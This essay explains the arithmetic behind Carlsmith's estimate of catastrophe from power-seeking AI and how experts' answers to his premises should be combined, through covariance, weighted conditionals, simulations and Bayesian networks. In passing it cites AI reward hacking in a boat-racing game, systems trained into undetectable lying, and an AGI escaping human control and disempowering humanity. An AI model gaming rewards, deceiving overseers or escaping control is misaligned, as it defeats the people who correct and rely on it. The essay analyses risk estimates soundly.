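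The 35% replaces the second and third premises of the longer version, which together give 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%. It can be higher because it also includes worlds without strong incentives. Those worlds have a probability of 20% once APS systems are feasible and must account for the extra 3 percentage points, so Carlsmith's numbers imply that about 15% of them meet the condition. This is lower than the 40% for worlds with strong incentives, as it should be, because a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive when there is little reason to build it.

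The last step matches the six premises less closely. Every catastrophe that satisfies the six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high as the longer one, but it gives 4.55% instead of 5.14%. To be consistent, the final probability would have to be at least 22.6%, not 20%. Both results round to 5%, and the discrepancy is small compared with a range of 1% to 40%.

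The other two versions ask about avoiding catastrophe. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible. If they do, there is a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is an 80% chance that deployed systems still don't disempower humanity. Any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe, so we add the three branches:

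0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 95.45%.

Multiplying the three positive figures would give only the probability of the last branch, 18%. The longer positive version has six premises, each with a probability of 100% minus the original figure, and gives a 94.9% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

The agreement between these versions is weak evidence that 5% is right. Each positive version uses the complements of the numbers in a negative one, so the two have to agree. The exercise did test whether Carlsmith still believed each number when he saw it the other way round. The three-premise version is a better test because he had to estimate two new numbers. But he already knew the answer from the longer version, had become used to thinking in six premises, and used the same 65% for the first premise every time. He doubted that the rewording did much to remove bias, though he found the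 cross-check somewhat helpful.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six original numbers in place, so it is unclear which ones he would change. Setting the first two to 100% would raise the product to just 9.9%, so he must have become more worried about a later premise, or about catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

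Carlsmith explained the change in an essay in May 2023. His original numbers implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if people developed APS systems by 2070. When he imagined actually facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that. The problem was hard to see in the 5% total but became clear when he divided it by the probability of the first premise. Anyone with a chain of estimates can do the same check after each step by asking whether the product of the remaining numbers is what they would believe if all the premises so far had turned out to be true.

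Carlsmith's estimate should rise if the first premise comes true, even if he made no mistake. On his 2021 numbers, the risk from this pathway had a 65% chance of rising to 7.9% and a 35% chance of falling to zero, which still averages to 5.1%. He illustrates this with a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign a mile before the place where it would be. They should expect to see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, although they will probably survive.

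If a person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, the chance that it will at least double is at most one half, and the chance that it will rise tenfold is at most one tenth. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled soon after he published it, which by his own earlier reasoning should have been less than 50% likely. He thought he might have received enough new evidence to justify the change, but he might also have been wrong in 2021, in which case correcting the number was better than staying consistent with it.

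### Updating the later premises in 2026

Companies now spend heavily on building AI agents, so someone in late 2026 might reasonably treat the first two premises as true. Dividing 5.14% by the combined probability of those premises, 52%, gives 9.9%. That figure is right for someone who accepts Carlsmith's numbers and learns only that the two premises will come true sometime before 2070. Someone who has watched them come true also knows when and how it happened, so 9.9% may not be the right figure for them.

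The 9.9% is an average over all the ways in which the first two premises could have come true:

P(catastrophe | premises 1 and 2) = the sum, over every way, of P(that way | premises 1 and 2) × P(catastrophe | that way).

The overall probability of catastrophe is an average over the different ways advanced AI might be developed, such as a breakthrough by a single government in the 2060s or a commercial race in the 2020s. Once we know which of them happened, we should use the probability for that case, which could be well above or below the average.

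If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, the third, fourth and fifth premises become more likely. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about the third was that researchers might have 50 years to make progress on alignment, and they will have had only a few of those years. The fourth and fifth become more likely because failures have more time to happen and grow before 2070. This last effect weakens if the years pass safely, just as a driver's remaining risk of an accident falls as the journey goes on.

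Carlsmith was most worried about alignment if developers kept using something like today's machine learning, in which they select systems for good behavior without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. If APS systems were built this way, the third premise would be more likely than his estimate, which averages over all methods. The fourth premise would be less likely if companies mostly used agents as parts of larger systems, with people checking the important steps. But Carlsmith expected competition to discourage such checks, because human reviewers would slow the machines down.

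Rapid progress in capabilities makes the fifth premise more likely if it leaves people less time to learn from failures and respond. It could also make the premise less likely, if developers can use trustworthy AI systems to find and stop dangerous ones. In either case, progress should change someone's estimate only if it differs from what they assumed when estimating the later premises, because they have already counted the progress they expected.

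Evidence of misaligned behavior bears most directly on the third premise. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them. In one experiment, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles and crashed repeatedly because this earned more points than finishing the race. But she found no public examples of AI systems seeking power in misaligned ways. Any genuine case since then makes the third premise more likely, because Carlsmith had no such evidence in 2021. How much more likely depends on what a person already expected. Several researchers Hadshar interviewed said examples played only a small part in their concern, so they have less reason to change their minds when examples appear.

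The same cases could raise or lower the probability of the fourth premise. Much of Carlsmith's hope about that premise rested on "warning shots", which are early failures in systems still weak enough for people to control. If developers respond by fixing the underlying objectives, a later trillion-dollar failure becomes less likely. If they only penalize the lies they catch, they may train a system to lie in ways they can't detect. A drop in reported incidents is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that systems are safer or that they have become better at hiding what they do. It should still count as some evidence of safety, since Carlsmith criticizes people who accept evidence only when it makes them more worried.

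One piece of evidence can affect several premises. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Because Pachocki has inside knowledge, his view makes the third premise more likely. But he also expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the labs have shared safety standards. His expectation is weaker evidence than an actual slowdown, but slowdowns would make the fourth and fifth premises less likely, and perhaps the third as well, by giving researchers more time.

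Carlsmith has become more pessimistic about alignment. When he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He gave no deadline and did not limit the figure to the six premises, so it is not a direct update of his 5% estimate.

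Carlsmith's doubts about international cooperation were one reason he gave the fourth premise a fairly high probability in 2021. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he has since argued that the incentives may be better than people assume. He imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. The first country has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is going slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may outweigh the benefit of winning. Both countries might hold back if each believed that the other would.

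Credible signs of such an agreement would make the fourth and fifth premises less likely. A company that slowed down alone would have a smaller effect because its competitors could keep building dangerous systems.

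## Combining the reviewers' and superforecasters' answers

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's estimate. Open Philanthropy asked other people to read a draft of his report and answer the same six questions, and twelve made their reviews public. Their estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the questions to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their median estimate of the total risk was 1%.

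An obvious way to combine such different answers into a single forecast is to average the answers to each question and then multiply the averages. For the reviewers, this gives half the average of their individual overall estimates, because reviewers who thought one premise likely also tended to think the others likely.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) filled in a form whose questions each listed the earlier premises to assume were true. Open Philanthropy separately asked for the overall probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises held. The table gives five reviewers' answers, with Carlsmith's for comparison. The product is each person's six answers multiplied together.

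| | 1. Systems feasible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
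| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

The product of AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's answers is about 2 million times the product of Thorstad's, mostly because they disagreed on two premises. Kokotajlo thought the third premise was 750 times as likely as Thorstad did, and the fifth 190 times as likely. They differed by a factor of 4.5 on the second and 3 on the fourth, and they nearly agreed on the first and last. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and society's response to be poor.

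The anonymous engineer gave the fourth premise a probability of only 10% but gave the fifth 90%. They expected early failures to prompt fixes before anything caused a trillion dollars of damage. If that much damage happened anyway, the fixes would have failed, so a much higher probability for the fifth premise makes sense.

Aschenbrenner may have counted one of his doubts twice. He gave the fifth premise 20% because he expected rival AI systems, armed forces and control over computing hardware to keep dangerous systems in check. He added that he was mostly counting disempowerment that would be catastrophic. The sixth premise should then be close to certain, but he gave it 50% because he thought most misalignment would be subtle. If he had given it 95%, his total would have been 1.0% instead of 0.5%.

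Reviewers may also have had different events in mind. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whose answers multiply to 0.4%, wrote in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he was unsure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment. He gave the example of the world in Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, which is run by software copies of human minds, and could see a case for counting it or not. Carlsmith replied that it would depend on whether the copies count as human and how far people had intended the change. If one person counts such a world and another doesn't, the average of their answers isn't the probability of any particular event.

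### Why the averages multiply to too little

Nine reviewers gave usable numbers for all six premises: the five in the table, plus Garfinkel, Ben Levinstein, Neel Nanda and Christian Tarsney. Soares answered the three-premise version instead, and two others left a premise out. If we average the nine answers to each premise and multiply the six averages, we get 5.6%. If we multiply each person's answers first and then average the nine products, we get 11.2%.

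A forecast with two steps, A and then B, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an optimist gives A a probability of 20%, and B a probability of 20% if A happens. A pessimist gives 80% for both. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But the optimist's probability that both events happen is 4% and the pessimist's is 64%, so the average of their overall forecasts is 34%.

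The missing 9 percentage points are the covariance of the two sets of answers, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Let *a* be one person's P(A) and *b* the same person's P(B|A). Then, across the group,

mean(*ab*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*).

To see why, write each *a* as mean(*a*) + *d* and each *b* as mean(*b*) + *e*, where *d* and *e* are the person's distances from the group averages. Multiplying these out gives four terms:

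*ab* = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + mean(*a*) × *e* + mean(*b*) × *d* + *de*.

The distances average to zero across the group, so the two middle terms disappear when we average. That leaves the average of *de*, which is by definition the covariance. In the example, *d* and *e* are both −0.3 for the optimist and both +0.3 for the pessimist, so *de* is 0.09 for each.

If the people who thought A likely tended to think B unlikely, the covariance would be negative, and multiplying the average probabilities would give a higher result than averaging each person's product. The two methods would give the same result if everyone agreed on the probability of one of the steps, because the covariance would then be zero.

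We can apply the identity to the nine reviewers by treating the first three premises as one step and the last three as another. On average, the reviewers gave the first step a probability of 24.4%, and the second 29.8% if the first happened. The product of those averages is 7.3%, and the covariance adds 3.9 percentage points to make 11.2%. Averaging each premise separately, instead of each half as a whole, lowers the product from 7.3% to 5.6%.

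The answers are probably correlated because they depend on a few broader judgments. In an exchange with Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggested three: whether AI capabilities will advance quickly or be concentrated among a few actors, whether society is generally incompetent, and whether the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about things in general. He thought a good argument should make any such factor a separate premise, so that people could disagree about it once, openly, instead of letting it affect several answers.

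### The right conditional probability for a group

Suppose we decide that the group's probability for any event is the average of its members' probabilities. By the definition of conditional probability, it follows that

group P(B|A) = mean(*ab*) / mean(*a*) = sum of *ab* / sum of *a*.

This is a weighted average of the answers about B, in which each person's weight is the probability they gave to A. For the optimist and the pessimist, it is

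(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.68,

and 0.5 × 0.68 gives the correct 34%. At a later step, a person's weight is the product of all their earlier answers.

These weights follow from Bayes' theorem, as with the hard and easy worlds in the first section. The optimist and the pessimist start with equal weight, but the pessimist thought A was four times as likely as the optimist did, and so gets four times the weight if A happens. A person who was sure that A would not happen gets no weight in the forecast of what follows A.

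The table applies this rule to the nine reviewers.

| Premise | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Weighting slightly lowers the average probability of the second premise, partly because Thorstad and the anonymous engineer thought the systems would probably be feasible but were less convinced of the incentives. It raises the average for the fifth premise by 20 percentage points. By that step, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 59% of the weight, while Thorstad has 0.003%. His answer of 0.5% lowers the simple average a good deal, but it concerns a situation he thought would almost certainly never arise.

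The weighted averages combine correctly, but that doesn't make 11.2% a good forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 73% of that figure, and without Kokotajlo the average of the products would be 7.1%. The median of the nine products is only 3.5%, or 2.9% without him. The reviewers were also not a random sample of experts, so a different choice of people could have given a very different average.

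Geometric means avoid the problem with multiplication. The geometric mean of nine numbers is the ninth root of their product, so the geometric means of the six steps multiply to the geometric mean of the nine totals, which is 1.2%. But the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and their geometric means may not. If one person gives an event 90% and another gives it 10%, the geometric mean is 30% for the event happening and 30% for it not happening. Geometric means are also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Without Thorstad's answers, the result would be 4.7%.

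### The superforecasters' medians

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' review. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, read Carlsmith's report and answered the questions independently. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters could add forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for final updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

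| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
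| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises and much lower probabilities to each of the last three. They disagreed with him most about whether serious damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, and their median for that premise was an eighth of his figure. They gave only 40% to the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them there because the question is largely ethical.

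The superforecasters' medians from May multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their stated total, while their medians from September multiply to three times the stated total. The nine reviewers' answers also give different results depending on how they are combined. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their individual products is 3.5%.

Medians have no rule like the one for averages. Suppose three people answer two questions, and for each question the answers are 10%, 50% and 90%. The median for each is 50%, so the medians multiply to 25%. The median of the three people's products depends on who gave which answers:

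| | First person | Second person | Third person | Median product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% × 10% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 9% |
| Group 2 | 90% × 50% = 45% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 10% × 10% = 1% | 45% |

The two groups have the same median answer to each question, so analysts can't tell from these medians whether the median product is 9% or 45%. They need each person's full set of answers, which they can multiply together for each person before taking the median of the products.

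The individual answers from September 2022 are public, and 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each of these 20 people's answers together gives a median of 0.14% and an average of 1.5%. Multiplying the average answers to each premise instead gives 0.9%, so covariance matters here too. More than half of the 1.5% comes from one person, who thought the third and fourth premises were certain and whose answers multiply to 16%. Using the average instead of the median changes the result by a factor of ten, much more than the error from multiplying averages.

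The published medians for May 2023 are not enough to determine how much of the gap between 0.2% and 1% comes from combining medians. Some of it may come from people whose overall estimate differed from the product of their own answers.

The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median probability that AGI would exist by 2070 was 40%. Their median probability that, if it did, losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200 was 6%. Multiplying the two medians gives 2.4%, with the same caution as before. This is consistent with the 1% for 2070 because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen. Their 80% probability that Carlsmith's advanced systems would be feasible by 2070 is harder to reconcile with their 40% for AGI. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith questioned whether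 they differ enough to justify so large a gap.

Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing the results, but he did not move far toward the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts in a separate 2022 tournament did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. That is a reason not to favor either group on short-term questions, but weak evidence about who will be right about 2070.

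### Direct and multiplied estimates from the same person

A person can estimate the probability of catastrophe directly or multiply their answers to the six premises, and the two results should agree if they describe the same event. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that his total was higher partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for reaching too low a probability by listing many steps and multiplying estimates that are not properly conditioned on the earlier steps.

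Kokotajlo's first three answers multiply to 52%, so he could not have reached 65% even if he had given 100% to every later premise. Either some of those three answers were too low, or his total included catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for all six premises together and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, according to the summary of *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

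Soares also thought the product of his own answers was a little low. He gave the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that he had not fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy, and he saw some further risk from catastrophes that would not meet all three conditions. His answers leave a 23% chance of avoiding the catastrophe that the premises describe, mostly because he gave a 15% chance that the systems would not be feasible by 2070.

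Garfinkel, whose estimate was at the low end, was also surprised by his result. His answers multiply to 0.4%, but he commented that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought that having so many steps might have biased him downward, even if the argument needs all of them.

Good Judgment told the superforecasters that people might fail to condition on the earlier premises or might avoid extreme probabilities. It then asked them whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. In the numbers from September 2022, 17 of the 21 superforecasters have a single stated total that can be compared with the product of their six answers. The two match after rounding for 13 of those 17.

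This agreement is weak evidence that the superforecasters' direct judgments matched the products of their six answers, because they could have multiplied those answers to get the overall estimate. The four who gave a different overall estimate are more informative about how direct judgments compare with the products.

| Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
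| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave a total higher than their product, as the multiple-stage fallacy predicts. But the fallacy at the last step alone can't explain the first two totals. The superforecaster who stated 5% had given the first four premises only a 2.4% chance of all being true, and the one who stated 15% had given the first five a 4.1% chance. Like Kokotajlo, they must have set earlier answers too low, set the total too high, or included other catastrophes in it. Another superforecaster gave a total of "20% or around 0%", with six answers that multiply to 0.0002%.

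A difference between the two estimates does not show which is better. Garfinkel's couple of percent might have been a vague impression that he corrected by answering the six questions, or answering them might have led him to a number that was too low. In an essay, niplav (2024) asks whether multiplying conditional probabilities improves on a direct estimate, and concludes that it works surprisingly well despite good arguments against it. Testing whether it improves estimates for a particular kind of question requires cases in which people made both estimates and later learned the answer.

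## Replacing single numbers with distributions and networks

Someone who gives a premise a 40% probability may be fairly sure of that number or may have almost no idea. The forecasts so far treat both cases alike, because the product of six numbers doesn't depend on how sure people are of them. Several modelers have rebuilt Carlsmith's chain with a range of possible values for each premise. One of them concluded that the risk is much lower than most people who worry about AI believe, but this conclusion depends on the wrong kind of average.

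### Drawing each premise from a survey

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that AGI would be invented, set no deadline, and had a step to rule out catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI system to cause.

| If AGI is invented, and given the steps above | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
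|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
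| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates, a health economist, then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilizations. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, so the answers usually come from several people. It then multiplies the six answers and records the product. Bates ran this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in a world we might live in.

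Just over half of the products were below 3%, so Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Calculating it exactly would mean multiplying the odds for all 5,000 products, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability.

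Most of the products are low because a single low answer makes a product low, and no high answer can make up for it. In Bates's example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and adding a final answer of 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, though its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

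### The mean and the median of a simulated risk

Bates is right about how the products behave, but the probability of catastrophe is about 9.7%, not 1.6%. To calculate it, we multiply each possible world's risk by the chance that we live in that world, then add the results. With 5,000 equally likely worlds, this is the ordinary mean of the products. The total can't be 1.6% if 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, because those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

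In a chain of six steps, the mean can be far from a typical product. Suppose half the people surveyed answer 10% to each question and half answer 90%, so the average for every step is 50%.

| How the six answers are chosen | Mean product | Products below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is 50% | 1.6% | None |
| 10% or 90%, drawn independently for each step | 1.6% | 89% |
| All 10% or all 90% | 26.6% | 50% |

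In the second row, the median product is only 0.07%, but the mean is still 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. A few very high products, such as the 53% from six answers of 90%, offset the many tiny ones. Drawing the answers independently therefore greatly changes the median but not the probability of catastrophe.

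Bates defended the focus on the spread by comparing the world to a house that an incompetent electrician may have wired. If he did, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. Suppose the owner's overall estimate is 10%, which means there is an 18% chance that this electrician did the work. There is then an 82% chance that the risk is only 1%, but an insurer who charged on that basis would lose money. The spread matters for a different decision, whether to pay for an inspection. Bates likewise recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

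That advice assumes the spread comes from facts someone could discover. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, one person might answer 50% because they think the outcome is like a coin toss. Another might give the same answer because they think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Research could help the second person much more than the first, but the simulation treats their answers identically. It measures how much people disagree, so the share of products below 3% isn't the probability that the world has a fixed risk below 3%.

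### When high answers go together

Picking each answer separately also removes any correlation between one person's answers. Bates acknowledged that the method could fail if the answers were correlated. Commenters thought they probably were, because some people are more optimistic about AI in general than others.

Bates replied with a table of correlations between the survey answers. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, mostly because of correlations involving the alignment question, but Bates judged that the result would still hold. Another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing those products with the simulated ones.

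| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Missing answers in the survey may account for a little of the difference. Bates considered the change in the first column too small to undermine the approach. But the geometric mean is a poor test of correlation, because the geometric mean of a set of products is the same however people's answers are paired. This is also nearly true for odds when the probabilities are small, since the two are then almost equal. The ordinary mean is much more sensitive to the pairing, and it nearly doubles. Giving every respondent equal weight produces a forecast of 17.3%, about 11 times the headline figure.

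The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from how the numbers are averaged, not from including uncertainty. The averages in the survey table are geometric means of odds, which give extreme answers more influence. For example, answers of 50% and 99% have an ordinary average of 74.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 91%. Ordinary averages for the six steps multiply to 9.7%, the same as the mean of the simulated products. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarizing those products with a geometric mean.

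Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for combining different people's predictions because it has performed well on past questions. Used that way, it should combine each person's overall forecast, which gives 2.3% here. Because this treats the numbers as competing forecasts, not as the risks in different possible worlds, it doesn't support the claim about which world we probably live in. The headline figure also depends heavily on extreme answers, and it rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

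### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain, built in Analytica, a program for drawing and running models as diagrams. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider, or choose the answers of Carlsmith or one of his reviewers. The model is part of a larger effort, described in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate.

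The model can then replace each answer with a range. It converts the probability to the logarithm of its odds, which can be any number, and draws values from a bell curve centered on that number. Converting these values back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. The width of the curve can match how much Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed. When the curves are centered on the reviewers' median answers, half of the simulated risks are below 1% and about a tenth are above 15%.

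Martin and colleagues used the model to repeat Bates's experiment with Carlsmith's numbers. As they widened the range around each premise's probability, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because they held each premise's median fixed. Widening the range around a median of 95%, for example, lowers the mean because the range has more room to extend downward than upward.

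They also explain why the method works for aliens but not for catastrophe. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had 10 billion civilizations besides ours or none. The average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. For aliens, we want to know how likely the number is to be zero. That depends on the low end of the distribution, so more uncertainty can make an empty galaxy more likely. The risk of catastrophe is itself a probability, so we have to average over everything that might determine it.

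Another reason to distrust the median is that more uncertainty can lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on how the chain is worded. If catastrophe requires every step to happen, more uncertainty about each step lowers the median risk. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, more uncertainty about each of them lowers the median chance of survival, so catastrophe appears more likely. Martin and colleagues point out that being less sure can't make the world both safer and more dangerous.

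The model draws a probability for each of the six premises independently, although its authors say that the covariances are probably not zero, so it can't show how much the mean would rise if high probabilities tended to occur together. Users can, however, account for doubts about the chain as a whole by entering a second estimate and choosing how much weight to give each one. The second estimate is based on broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of extinction or of transformative technology have been wrong. If the chain gives 5%, the second estimate is 1%, and the chain gets three times the weight, the weighted average is 4%. Someone who thinks arguments of this kind are often wrong can then allow for that once, instead of lowering the probabilities of all six premises.

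### A network with a shared cause

A Bayesian network represents why several steps might become more likely together, which neither simulation does. It uses a diagram in which each event is a node. Arrows run to a node from its parents, the events that directly affect its probability. The arrows can't form a loop. Every node has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalizing these networks.

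The smallest useful example of a network has three nodes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company's safety tests are unreliable. The tests' reliability affects both whether the company releases a dangerous system and whether its staff stop the system in time.

| | If the tests are unreliable | If the tests are reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a dangerous system | 50% | 10% |
| Staff fail to stop it in time | 80% | 20% |

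There are no arrows between the two later events, so they are independent once we know whether the tests are reliable. The probability that both happen is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 17.2%.

The marginal probabilities are 26% for the release and 44% for the failure to stop it, and their product is only 11.4%. The hard and easy worlds in the first section have the same structure, with the type of world as the parent node.

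This network needs five numbers: one for the tests and two for each of the other events. An ordinary chain needs only two, a 26% chance of release and a 66% chance that staff fail after a release, which also multiply to 17.2%. The network is therefore no more accurate than a chain whose probabilities are properly conditional, but it is useful when an estimate changes. If the tests improve and the chance that they are unreliable falls from 40% to 20%, the network's result falls to 9.6%. Someone using the chain might lower the first probability from 26% to 18%, forget to lower the second from 66% to 53%, and get 11.9%.

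We can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. If the company releases a dangerous system, the probability that its tests are unreliable rises from 40% to 77%. Pearl's later work distinguishes observing an event from causing it. For example, if a company with many products has never released a dangerous one, that is some evidence that its tests work, but it is no evidence if a court has blocked all the company's releases.

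### Pilditch's network

Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modeling complex inferences who says he is not an expert on AI, proposed a network of 11 nodes for estimating the risk from misaligned AGI. He organized it like a murder case. To cause a catastrophe, an AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (escaping human control) and the means (enough power). Someone also has to build it, and people may not have an incentive to.

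Five of the nodes have no parents. For 2070, Pilditch gives a 65% probability that the hardware is available and affordable, 65% that there is a workable design, and 20% that an AGI could reach enough of the world's infrastructure to cause a catastrophe. He gives a 50% probability that users can't recognize an AGI's dangerous features, and 40% that they don't understand the system they put it into.

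A workable design is a parent of the motive, the opportunity, the means and the construction of the AGI, so if there is no such design, none of them can happen. We can calculate the network's result from its central values in four steps:

1. The probability that the hardware, the design and the access to infrastructure are all in place is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 8.45%.
2. Given a workable design, misaligned goals and escape from control each have a probability of 80% if users don't understand their own system and 60% if they do. The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 47.2%.
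3. If all of this holds, there is an 80% chance of an incentive when users can't see the danger but only 1% when they can, for an average of 40.5%.
4. With an incentive, construction and then catastrophe each have a probability of 95%. Without one, the figures are 50% and 10%. The average is 0.405 × 0.95² + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 39.5%.

The product of 8.45%, 47.2% and 39.5% is 1.6%. Pilditch published a figure of 1.68% instead because he ran the network 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges around these values. His figure for 2100 is 6.5%.

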